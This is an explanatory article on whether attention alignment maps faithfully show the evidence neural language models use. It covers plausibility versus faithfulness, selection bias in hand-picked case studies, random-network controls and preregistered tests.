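# Do attention alignment maps show the evidence a model uses, and can inspected examples prove it?

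## What an alignment map is, and what it would mean for it to be faithful

An attention alignment map is a picture of the weights that a neural network puts on the parts of its input. Many networks that handle language, sound or images contain an attention step, which computes a weighted average of vectors, one for each word, slice of a recording or patch of an image. The attention weights are non-negative and sum to one across positions, so they are easy to show as shades of colour over the input. Papers have included such pictures since the method first appeared, usually for a few chosen inputs, and often with a remark about what the model relied on to produce its answer.

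Researchers have argued over that remark since 2019, partly because they use the same map to answer different questions. Knowing where the attention weights come from helps clarify those questions.

### Soft alignment in translation

Attention began in machine translation. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) started from a design with two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a running state forward. The encoder reads the source sentence, and the decoder writes the translation. Earlier versions compressed the whole source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and their translations got much worse as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau and colleagues instead kept one vector per source word and had the decoder compute a new mixture of those vectors before writing each word. On 3,003 English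 sentences to be translated into French, this raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

The calculation runs as follows. The encoder turns each source word $j$ into a hidden state $h_j$. Because it reads the sentence both forwards and backwards, $h_j$ carries information about the whole sentence, though mostly about the words near position $j$ (this spread of information between positions is context mixing). Before the decoder writes output word $i$, a small network $a$ compares the decoder's last state $s_{i-1}$ with every hidden state and returns a score for each. A softmax function then turns the scores into weights, and the weights give an average:

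$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j$$

The decoder predicts the next word from the average $c_i$, its own state and the previous output word. Training adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the model.

Take "the white house", which becomes "la maison blanche", with invented numbers. Suppose that just before "maison" the scores are 0.5 for "the", 1.0 for "white" and 3.0 for "house". Their exponentials are 1.65, 2.72 and 20.09, which add up to 24.45 (after rounding), and dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.07, 0.11 and 0.82. If the hidden states had only two entries each, say (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), the average would come to (1.71, 0.93). In the 2014 model each hidden state had 2,000 entries. The same steps for the other two French words might give this:

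| | the | white | house |
|---|---|---|---|
| la | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| maison | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| blanche | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

An alignment map is the table with each number replaced by a shade. Bahdanau and colleagues used shades from black for 0 to white for 1, with English words along one side and French words along the other. The bright squares mostly followed the diagonal, except where the two languages order words differently. For "European Economic Area", they matched "zone" with "Area", "économique" with "Economic", and "européenne" with "European", reversing the English order. For "the man", the weights for "l'" covered both English words, which makes sense because the form of a French article depends on the noun after it.

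They called this a soft alignment. A hard alignment links a word to definite counterparts in the other language, while a soft one spreads the link over several words in different proportions. They also described $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that output word $i$ is a translation of source word $j$. The formula only makes $\alpha_{ij}$ a mixing proportion, so whether it tracks translation has to be checked.

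### From one row to 144 grids

A text classifier's map is a single row of weights over the input, because the classifier writes no output sentence. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out the usual form: a recurrent encoder produces the hidden states, one attention step averages them into $h_\alpha = \sum_t \hat\alpha_t h_t$, and an output layer computes the prediction $\hat y = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$. When the input is a single text, there is no decoder state to compare the hidden states against, so a learned vector replaces it or the term is dropped, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) explain in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. In one of Jain and Wallace's maps, the word "waste" stands out in colour in a bad film review ("what a waste of time"), which the model scored at 0.01, close to the negative end.

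Transformers have many more weights to draw. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks and built a translation system out of attention layers. Each position sends out a query vector, which the layer compares with a key vector at every position it can draw on, and the resulting weights multiply a third set of vectors, the value vectors:

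$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector. Each attention step runs this calculation in eight parallel heads, each with its own learned parameters. The encoder has six layers, each with one attention step in which source positions draw on one another. The decoder also has six layers, each with two attention steps, one over the translation so far and one over the source sentence. That makes 18 attention steps with eight heads each, or 144 grids of weights for one sentence and its translation.

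So anyone who prints a transformer's map has to choose one grid or a way to combine several. For word alignment, a common recipe averages the heads within one layer and takes the source word with the largest average. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) applied this recipe to a six-layer German–English model and displayed the fifth layer, whose alignments were closest to those people had drawn by hand. A layer chosen this way will tend to look sensible regardless of how much it affects the output.

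### Three claims in one picture

A reader can take the bright square at "maison" and "house" to mean that these two words correspond. That claim is about the two sentences, so it can be checked without knowing how the model works. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) checked such claims against the output of fast-align, a program that aligns words statistically. It measured how often fast-align's choice was also the word with the highest attention weight, and how much of the total weight fell on fast-align's choices. According to the paper, attention arguably does not function as a word alignment, at least not in the way alignments did in older statistical systems.

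A second reader sees "waste" highlighted in the film review and thinks it looks like a good reason to call the review negative. This is a claim about people's judgement. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, so a model's highlights can be scored by their overlap with the human ones. As the paper notes, a high overlap does not establish that the model relied on those words.

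The third claim is that the highlighted items drove the output. Only this claim concerns the evidence a model uses. Jain and Wallace found it implicit in the common practice of presenting attention as an explanation, and as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested it.

In practice, a position can receive a large attention weight and still contribute little to the prediction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained their model on 1.9 million sentence pairs and compared its weights with 508 hand-aligned pairs. Many English words had most of their weight on the final full stop of the German sentence or on the invisible marker after it. These mistakes made up 60.6% of all alignment errors in the best layer. But the value vectors at one or both of those positions had almost zero length, so a large weight there meant that very little of the German sentence reached the decoder. The prediction then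 relied on the English already written. In "ladies and gentlemen", the word "gentlemen" depended heavily on "ladies". When the researchers added small random noise to the German words and then to the English ones, the changes in output probability fitted this account, though they worked through the details on only one sentence.

The map in that case is a poor word alignment, but it still carries information about the model. Extracting that information takes some knowledge. A reader who took the bright square at face value would conclude that a full stop was the reason for "gentlemen".

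### Plausible and faithful

The terms "plausible" and "faithful" distinguish these judgements. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

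Suppose nearly all the positive training examples for a film-review classifier came from one website, with the site's name at the bottom of each review, and the classifier learned to rely on that name. A map that highlights "brilliant" and "moving" would then be plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlights the site's name would be faithful, although most people would think it was a software error.

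Jacovi and Goldberg use an example to show that a map's usefulness does not make it faithful either. A system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users will trust the better-looking maps and so do better at their task, yet none of the maps reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about settings such as a courtroom, where a judge reads a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. In such settings, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

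In one narrow sense an attention map can hardly be wrong, since it shows the weights used in the average. The open question is whether one can trace those weights from positions inside the network to the words a person typed, and then connect those words to the output. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), a reply to Jain and Wallace, argues in part that the verdict on attention as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

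### Necessary, sufficient or merely influential

"Drove the output" is still imprecise. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out that someone who calls a word important may be predicting either that the output will change if the word changes, or that the output will stay the same as long as the word stays. The word is necessary in the first case and sufficient in the second. Their example is a hate speech detector given the sentence "I hate women". In a good detector, "women" should be fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not be sufficient, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

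They define both as probabilities over texts $c$ in the neighbourhood of the input. Let $a$ be the word at position $i$, $a'$ some replacement, $y$ the model's output and $y'$ the other output. Then

$$\text{necessity} = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\big)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\big)$$

where the arrow means putting a word into position $i$. Necessity is thus the chance that taking the word out flips the output, and sufficiency the chance that putting it in does. To estimate them, Balkır and colleagues had a language model rewrite parts of the sentence in fluent English. They counted how often the output changed when the rewritten part included the word, and how often it survived when everything rewritten lay elsewhere.

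A word can also be influential without being either. If deleting it lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.85, the word has an effect, but the model still predicts "positive".

A map can be faithful under one of these readings and unfaithful under another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier gives "a brilliant and moving film" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Removing either "brilliant" or "moving" lowers the probability to 0.93, removing both lowers it to 0.50, and "brilliant" alone gives 0.94. If a map highlights only "brilliant", the highlighted word is sufficient but not necessary. There is also no good way to colour the two words separately, because removing either one lowers the probability by 0.02 while removing both lowers it by 0.45. Jacovi and Goldberg note that people who treat heat-maps as explanations assume that each part of the input contributes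 independently of the others. That assumption fails here because either word can stand in for the other.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace much of the field's confusion to this looseness. They argue that a set of highlighted words can be interpreted in more than one way. It could mean that the output depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it, while a full set of scores could rank the words or predict how much the output will change. They rewrote eight published criteria of faithfulness in one mathematical form and found that the criteria differ in which claim they test, which altered inputs they compare, and how they combine the results. For three of the criteria, they prove that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that faithfulness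 is an "incompletely specified" relation, which one has to complete according to what the explanation is for. Their analysis covers only tests that leave the model fixed and change its input, so tests that swap the attention weights would need a separate analysis.

### A matter of degree

Even when the claim is precise, a strict yes or no is rarely useful. An explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg infer that every method will give explanations that don't match the model on some inputs, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. In 2020 they thought the field was spending too much effort on finding counterexamples, and they proposed grading faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for some models and tasks (film reviews, say) but not others, or for some inputs to a model but not the rest.

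Judging faithfulness separately for each input matters for papers that discuss single examples. The map for one review can be accurate even if the method often fails, so an accurate map for one review is little evidence that the map for the next is accurate.

### Faithfulness as successful prediction

Several proposals from 2026 make the standard more concrete by testing what an explanation predicts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions. First, the explanation's scores must predict how much the output changes under a stated family of interventions, to within a stated tolerance $\xi$. This means that $|\Delta \ell - \hat\Delta \ell| \le \xi$, where $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in the model's score for an output word and $\hat\Delta \ell$ is the change that the explanation implies. Second, the interventions must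 be of a kind that appeared in training, because otherwise the model may only be reacting to a strange-looking input when a word is removed. Their model, Steerling-8B, was trained on text with words masked out, so masking a word is an intervention of this kind.

Attention maps fit this definition awkwardly. A weight of 0.82 on "house" does not imply any particular change in the probability of "maison". Someone has to supply a rule, for example that deleting a word with more weight changes the output more, and any test then evaluates the map and the rule together. The condition on training is also hard to meet. Read strictly, it rules out deletion tests on most older classifiers, which were never trained on sentences with missing words. Fluent rewriting of the kind Balkır and colleagues used is one way to keep the altered inputs closer to the training data.

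*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) is stricter about what counts as an explanation. It reserves the label "inherently faithful" for claims that running the model can settle, such as "with this edit to the input, the model chooses that action". It treats anything inferred from intermediate quantities, which include attention weights, as potentially unfaithful evidence. The paper acknowledges that each inherently faithful claim covers only one edit, and that a broader summary may tell people more.

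Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, look at behaviour on related inputs. On their view a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They measure the share of the observer's possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

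An observer whose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% has made up a third of the shortfall from 100%. On this measure, 18 language models' written explanations of their own answers scored between 11% and 37% across 7,000 pairs of related questions. The test could be adapted to maps by showing an observer the map for one review and asking them to predict the classifier's verdict on a slightly different one. This is a better test than the user studies that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, because the observer has to predict the model's answer rather than the right one.

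A map can still help predict a model's behaviour without showing what causes it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which examines verbal descriptions of a model's internal states, separates explanations used to forecast behaviour from explanations offered as evidence about the model. It holds that the content of the second kind has to match causal facts about the state, which can be tested by altering the state and watching what the model does. In the film-review example, a map that highlights "brilliant" will help an observer forecast the classifier's verdicts as long as enthusiastic reviews keep coming from the one website. Mayne and colleagues draw their related cases from real data because artificial edits often produce nonsense. In real data, however, the word and the website would mostly appear together, and it would take a review with one and without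 the other to show that the map highlights the wrong evidence.

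## How inspected examples are used as evidence about a model

*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), an overview of the ways transformers fail, describes printed attention maps as a standard way of explaining these models. An input whose map a paper shows and discusses as evidence about the model is an inspected example, or case study. The reasoning that leads from it to a claim about the model has four steps:

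1. A researcher chooses an input and draws its map.
2. The map highlights items that a knowledgeable person would also pick.
3. So the model used those items to produce this output.
4. So the model generally produces such outputs by using such items.

Papers rarely state all four. The figure usually covers the first two, and readers infer the other two, sometimes because the caption uses a phrase like "the model focuses on".

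Readers can treat an attention map as evidence about a model only if they know how the researcher chose the input. A map of the first input in a shuffled list supports different conclusions from a map picked as the best of two hundred, though the two may look the same in print.

Calling a map's highlights sensible means little unless other highlights would have counted as wrong. In "what a waste of time", most people would accept "waste" as a sensible highlight. But if the map had highlighted "time", someone could explain that reviewers mostly mention time when a film has wasted it, and if it had highlighted "what a", someone could say that the words start an exclamation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a picture can act as a Rorschach test and reinforce whatever the researcher already believes.

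An attention map of one example shows what a model uses in general only if the map is faithful, meaning it highlights what the model actually used, and the input is typical. Leavitt and Morcos argue that research on how trained models work too often leaves both assumptions unchecked. Either can fail without the other, since even a perfectly faithful map of an unusual input doesn't show what the model uses on other inputs.

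### Doctors, nurses and business news

A well-known example comes from *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019), which introduced a tool for drawing every attention head of a transformer. In one use case, Vig looked for gender bias in the small version of GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, by giving it two prompts that began "The doctor asked the nurse a question" and differed only in the pronoun that followed. After "She", the model answered the question, as if the nurse were speaking. After "He", it wrote that he asked her whether she had ever had a heart attack, which sounds like the doctor. Vig then examined a head whose patterns resembled coreference, the linking of a pronoun to the person it stands for. In that head, "She" put a large weight on "nurse", while "He" put more on "doctor". Vig inferred that the model is "heavily influenced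 by its perception of gender associated with words".

This is better than many case studies because the two prompts have the same words in the same order up to the pronoun, so position alone can't explain why the weights differ. The continuations are also evidence of bias without the map. The map suggests where in the network the bias arises, but the evidence for this is thinner. Vig picked one head out of 144 because its attention pattern looked like coreference, and did not test whether changing that head would change the continuation. The example also covers only one pair of occupations, with the doctor always asking and the nurse always answering. The paper's conclusion is worded more carefully than the use case and leaves the effect of attention on predictions to future work.

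Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues (2020), in *AttViz*, made a similar inference about a news classifier. They further trained BERT, a text-processing transformer from Google, to sort BBC articles into five topics, and it reached 96% accuracy on whole documents. Their tool shows each word's attention weight on itself, which they treat as a possible sign of relevance. For one short passage, they write that the label "business" can be linked to high attention at "trillion" and "uk".

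The business map highlights "trillion", which fits the label, but it also highlights "uk", which stands out in another figure in the paper where the model labelled the passage as politics. A word highlighted under both labels doesn't explain well why the model chose one over the other. The model also gave business and politics similar probabilities for the "trillion" passage. A reader who saw only the business map would not be able to see either problem.

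The main demonstration in *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that takes an image and text together. It shows one of the benchmark's 290,000 questions about film scenes, with a picture of a girl running towards a couple in a garden. The researchers selected the head with the highest average attention between image and text, which is a more neutral rule than picking the head with the nicest map. The attention weight for the word "plants" fell on the plants, and the weight for the girl fell on the girl.

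Aflalo and colleagues also measured how closely the weights for each person mentioned in the text matched that person's outline in the image, as drawn by a separate program. The average correlation was above 0.5 in the middle and later layers and below 0.1 in the early ones. This is stronger evidence than a picture, but it doesn't show whether the model needed to see the girl to pick its answer.

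*Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction* (2026) makes a more cautious claim. Its models take diffraction patterns as input, the series of peaks that a crystal produces when it scatters radiation. A crystal's symmetry makes certain peaks disappear. One caption describes attention on both large and small peaks as "consistent with the model learning systematic-absence rules", which means rules about the missing peaks. The same attention is also consistent with a model that compares the peaks with memorised patterns, since such a model would have to attend to them too. The paper prints six more maps, three from correct predictions and three from errors, and finds only a modest contrast between the two groups. It calls the maps diagnostics rather than proof of a mechanism.

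### How often papers rely on examples alone

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining models, drawn from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third supported their method only with anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. Quantitative evaluations appeared in 58% of the papers and studies with people in 22%, with some papers including both. The share relying only on anecdotes fell over the period.

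Measuring something isn't always an improvement, though. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties that a good explanation might have, and 73 of the papers measured only one. That property was often coherence, their term for agreement with what people already know or expect. Scoring maps for coherence measures only how plausible they are.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a much larger pool. Working with a librarian, they found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned something like a user evaluation or human feedback in the title or abstract. The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the pool, included a study with people.

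The gap between 0.7% and 22% is too large to be explained by a change in habits. Suh and colleagues could count a human study only if the paper's title or abstract mentioned it in the words they searched for, so they missed studies described only in the body. They consider that they may have undercounted tenfold, which would put the share at 7%. They also drew on a broader pool, since Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method. The 0.7% is best taken as a sign that few papers emphasize human testing.

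Both figures cover more than attention maps. Nauta and colleagues treat attention maps as one kind of heat-map, and heat-maps as one of 14 types of explanation. Suh and colleagues did not separate the types. A study with people also would not settle whether an explanation is faithful.

A third review, *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023), covered 52 papers about interactive visual tools for understanding and improving models. All of them included a case study, usually with one to three instances in which the tool seemed to help. Only about a third reported what happened to the model's performance when someone acted on an insight from the tool. The papers generally didn't describe how the successful instances were found, although one mentioned searching through many possibilities first. Subramonyam and Hullman point out that a tool can help at least once without helping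 on average, and that showing an average benefit requires more cases and a comparison with what experts would do without the tool.

### The arithmetic of selection

It takes very little searching to find a good figure. Suppose a method gives sensible-looking maps on 30% of inputs, and a researcher draws maps for ten inputs chosen at random. The chance that at least one looks right is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^{10} = 1 - 0.028 \approx 0.97$$

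A method that usually gives odd-looking maps will still yield a presentable figure 97% of the time. Ten tries will produce at least three good examples 62% of the time, and twenty tries will do so 96% of the time. Choosing among heads as well as inputs makes good examples even easier to find.

A map chosen as the best of ten is weak evidence of how good a method is. Suppose one method's maps look right on 30% of inputs and another's on 90%. In ten tries, either method will almost certainly produce at least one good map, so seeing that map shifts the odds towards the better method by a factor of only 1.03. If the researcher had drawn a single input at random and its map had looked right, the odds would have shifted by a factor of 0.9/0.3, or 3. Five good maps from five random draws would have shifted them by a factor of 3^5, or 243.

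Even five out of five leaves a lot of room, however. The lowest true rate that fits the result at the usual 95% level is the rate $p$ at which five successes in a row would happen 5% of the time:

$$p^5 = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.55$$

The method could fail on 45% of inputs and still produce this result often enough that we couldn't rule out that failure rate. Twenty successes out of twenty would raise the lower limit on the success rate to 86%, and 59 out of 59 would raise it to 95%. These are rates at which maps look right, so they measure only plausibility.

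People can select examples without being dishonest, as when someone browses for a clear one to put in a talk, and visualisation tools make browsing quick. Readers can't easily correct for the selection afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied a different kind of explanation from attention maps, one that describes a change to the input that would have altered the output. It found that even an auditor with a lot of access can fail to distinguish deliberate selection from ordinary variation, and it recommends setting the rules for producing and reporting explanations in advance.

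Researchers also choose how to analyse the model, and that choice can matter as much as the input. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studied circuits, small parts of a network that researchers single out as responsible for a behaviour, and reported a flip rate of 0.73 across defensible analysis choices. Standardising the most influential choice, the metric, removed only 0.14 of that. Attention maps might be more or less stable than circuits, but drawing one involves similar choices, such as how to combine the heads and where to set the colour scale.

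### Claims that could turn out to be false

Leavitt and Morcos think the main remedy is to make claims that evidence could contradict. As examples, they give a series of increasingly strong claims about feature-selective neurons, which are single units in a network that respond mostly to one kind of thing, such as curves. The table lists their claims, slightly shortened, next to corresponding claims about the GPT-2 head that linked "She" to "nurse".

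| Strength | Claim about neurons | Counterpart for the GPT-2 head |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. | Attention reveals how GPT-2 handles gender. |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist. | If GPT-2 is biased, some head should link "She" to "nurse". |
| Average | Switching off selective neurons should lower accuracy. | Switching off that head should make stereotyped continuations rarer. |
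| Strong | Accuracy should fall in proportion to how selective the neurons are, on inputs that contain the feature. If the network relies more on patterns spread over many neurons, removing those patterns should do more damage. | The effect should be larger for occupations where the head has a stronger preference. If the bias is spread over many heads, switching off groups of heads should matter more. |

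The very weak claims can't be shown to be false, because nobody has said what would count against them. The weak claims can be, but they are easy to satisfy, since it is unsurprising to find one head out of 144 that links the two words. Most attention figures support a weak claim. Claims at the average level and above are about causes, and a map alone isn't enough to establish them. The strong claims also include a rival explanation and the result that would favour it.

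A neuron can track a property that the network hardly depends on. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a network trained to predict text, in which researchers found a single neuron that tracked sentiment. The finding was memorable and became widely known. But when other researchers switched the neuron off, the network could still detect and label sentiment almost as well as before.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, apply the criticism to attention heat-maps by name, describing them as aids to intuition that often make no testable claim about a mechanism. They add that a finding should hold up on new kinds of input. In their toy example, every doctor in a translation model's training data is a man, and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine Spanish article might be tracking "doctor" or "male",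 and testing it on sentences like those in the training data can't show which. Vig's example leaves a similar but smaller gap in the evidence. The model may link "she" to "nurse" because of the occupation or because the nurse is the person being asked, and testing the sentence "The nurse asked the doctor a question" would help separate the two explanations.

Lee and colleagues are nearly as critical of methods that intervene on a model's internals. They note that several different internal features can appear to control the same behaviour, and that an intervention may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Selection is therefore a problem for causal tests too, and a striking result on one input does not establish that the intervention works on others.

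### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Many methods give plausible explanations even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

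Earlier evidence of this came from images. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues tested methods meant to highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. Many of the methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers replaced all the model's parameters with random values. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a classifier. They still looked right because people find outlines meaningful.

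*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher first chooses a score $T$ for how well the explanation fits, and computes it for the trained network. Then the researcher builds $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights, runs the same analysis on each, and counts how many score at least as well:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

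A small $\hat{p}$ means random networks seldom do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

For attention, suppose a researcher tests the "She" and "nurse" pattern on 50 sentences, each with one occupation that people associate with women and one that they associate with men. In the trained model's best head, "She" puts more weight on the stereotypically female occupation in 42 sentences. If none of 20 random networks reaches 42, $\hat{p}$ is 0.048. If three of them do, it is 4/21, or 0.19, and the pattern is no longer good evidence of anything the model learned. The researcher has to search for the best head in every random network too. If each of 144 heads favored one of the two occupations at random, the best head would typically favor the stereotypically female one in about 34 of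 the 50 sentences, so the expected score of 25 for a single head would be too low a baseline.

The paper's own experiments use probes, small classifiers trained to read a property off a model's hidden states. Probes on every layer of BERT told positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing, but the results at each layer were not significantly different from those for 100 copies of the model with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers gave significantly different results from the random copies. In a third experiment, probes on the final layers of Pythia-160m, a small language model, located places on the globe clearly better than probes on random versions of it, although the input vectors for the place names already contained much of the information. Comparing a trained model with random versions can therefore support a finding as well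 as undermine one.

For attention maps, the strength of the control depends on what the researcher compares. A common version checks only whether the map changes when the weights become random. Attention weights are computed directly from learned parameters, so they will usually pass. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised an image model's attention layers step by step, and its maps degraded, which the paper takes as a sign that the method is sensitive to the model. That is reassuring, but it rules out only a very bad method. Nauta and colleagues call this kind of check necessary but not sufficient, as does *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist. The test with the score $T$ is more demanding because it checks whether a random network can produce the same pattern that the researcher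 wants to explain.

How much a map appears to change also depends on how change is measured. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomised almost all the weights of several image classifiers and compared the maps before and after. Maps from LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that hide regions of an image and watch the output, kept a structural similarity of about 0.86 on two of the networks, even though the ranking of the pixels had changed a great deal. Both methods first divide the image into regions based on the image itself, so the outlines of those regions stay in the maps even when the model changes.

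### What a single example can establish

Single examples are legitimate evidence for some claims, and one map is enough to prove that something exists. Vig's figure shows that small GPT-2 has a head in which "She" gives a large weight to "nurse" in the example sentence, and a larger sample couldn't make this more certain. Leavitt and Morcos consider such proofs weak unless there was good reason to think that the thing didn't exist.

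One example can also refute a universal claim. A single English word whose largest weight is on a German full stop disproves the claim that the source word with the largest weight is always the translation. But few researchers make claims that strong, and one such example is almost no evidence against the claim that the largest weight is usually on the translation.

Finding bugs is probably the best practical reason to look at maps. In the film-review example, a developer who saw the website's name highlighted would check the training data. Even an unfaithful map is useful if it prompts a check that the developer would not otherwise have made, because the check itself shows whether there is a bug.

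Researchers also form hypotheses from maps. Vig noticed that many of GPT-2's heads put all their weight on the first word of the text, and guessed that a head does this when the pattern it responds to is absent. Škrlj and colleagues found that the first word also stood out in most of the rest of their news passages. They suggested that BERT's earlier training had caused this, or that first words do carry a lot of meaning. Researchers now call a position like this an attention sink, meaning that it receives much attention but carries little information about the answer. The gender example also led to a 2020 study of gender bias in language models, in which Vig and several colleagues intervened on the networks' internal parts and measured the effect.

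Critics of case studies mostly accept these uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, from its statistical requirements. Subramonyam and Hullman see nothing wrong with a few case studies in a paper that explores a new design, but they object when such a paper draws general conclusions about what works. One example is enough to support the caption "in this sentence, this head links 'She' to 'nurse'", but the claim "GPT-2 resolves pronouns by stereotype" requires many examples and evidence about causes.

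### A stronger case study

A researcher who wants to make the larger claim can still use attention maps but select and test the examples differently. For the GPT-2 head, the researcher might list occupation pairs and draw 50 sentences at random, with the doctor asking in some and the nurse asking in others. Before drawing any maps, the researcher writes down which word should get the larger weight in each sentence and how many failures would lead them to reject the claim. If the prediction holds in 40 of the 50, the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Readers learn much more from this than from a hand-picked map, including that they should expect exceptions.

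Researchers preregister a study by writing down their predictions in advance and filing them where others can check the date. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) answers the objection that this hinders discovery by explaining that researchers can still explore freely, provided they label the exploration as such. They can also preregister a range of models, prompts and settings, together with a rule for combining the results, so that nobody can pick out the one setting that worked. The paper is about testing the behaviour of AI agents, but the same plan would suit a study of attention heads and layers.

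Preregistered studies sometimes produce unwelcome results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the internal features of Google's Gemma model, fixed its hypotheses, analysis and rule for deciding between outcomes before anyone looked at the measurements. The result was the opposite of the prediction, and the paper reports the reversal in its title. A looser plan would have made it easy to keep adjusting the analysis until the expected answer appeared.

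The figure should include failures. The diffraction paper does this well by showing three correct cases and three errors, and comparing them revealed how little the maps differed. Leavitt and Morcos suggest showing where each example falls in the overall distribution. For the 50 sentences, that could mean printing the map with the largest gap between the two weights, the map with the median gap, and the map with the largest gap in the wrong direction.

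Random networks can serve as the control if the researcher searches each one for its best head in the same way. This tests whether the pattern comes from the architecture or the search. It doesn't show that the output depended on the highlighted words, so at least one of the written predictions should be about the output. The researcher can test such a prediction by deleting the words that the map ranks highest and checking whether the continuation changes more than it does after deleting the same number of words at random.

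## Whether a map that looks right to people shows what the model used

People who see sensible highlights often infer that the model used them. They supply their own explanation of how the highlighted item led to the answer, since the map doesn't contain one.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PaliGemma, a Google model that takes images and text and answers in text. Asked "Is the dog wearing a collar?" about a dog that was wearing one, the model answered "No", although its attention was concentrated in one tight spot on the dog. From the map, a reader might imagine that the model had inspected the dog's neck and found the collar. The map would look just as sensible beside either answer, so it can't explain why the model chose "No". In another case from the paper, the attention of a model called LLaVA formed three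 separate spots on a picture of three baseball players, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92.

When a map looks right to people, that gives some reason to think it shows what the model used. If a model relies on sensible evidence and its attention weights track that evidence, its maps should look right more often than chance. But a map can also look right when the model attended to the right item and then based its answer on something else.

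### Translation maps and word alignments

In translation, bilingual people can mark which words correspond, which gives researchers a reference to score maps against. An alignment program such as fast-align, which *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* used, can produce a reference with less work. In five of the paper's six language directions, the source word with the most attention matched fast-align's choice 72.5% to 78.0% of the time. From German to English, it matched only 14.9% of the time, and in the sentence that the paper prints, all the highlights seem to be one word off. Yet the German–English system translated well. The paper offers no intuitive explanation for the mismatch and notes that it also appeared with other training data.

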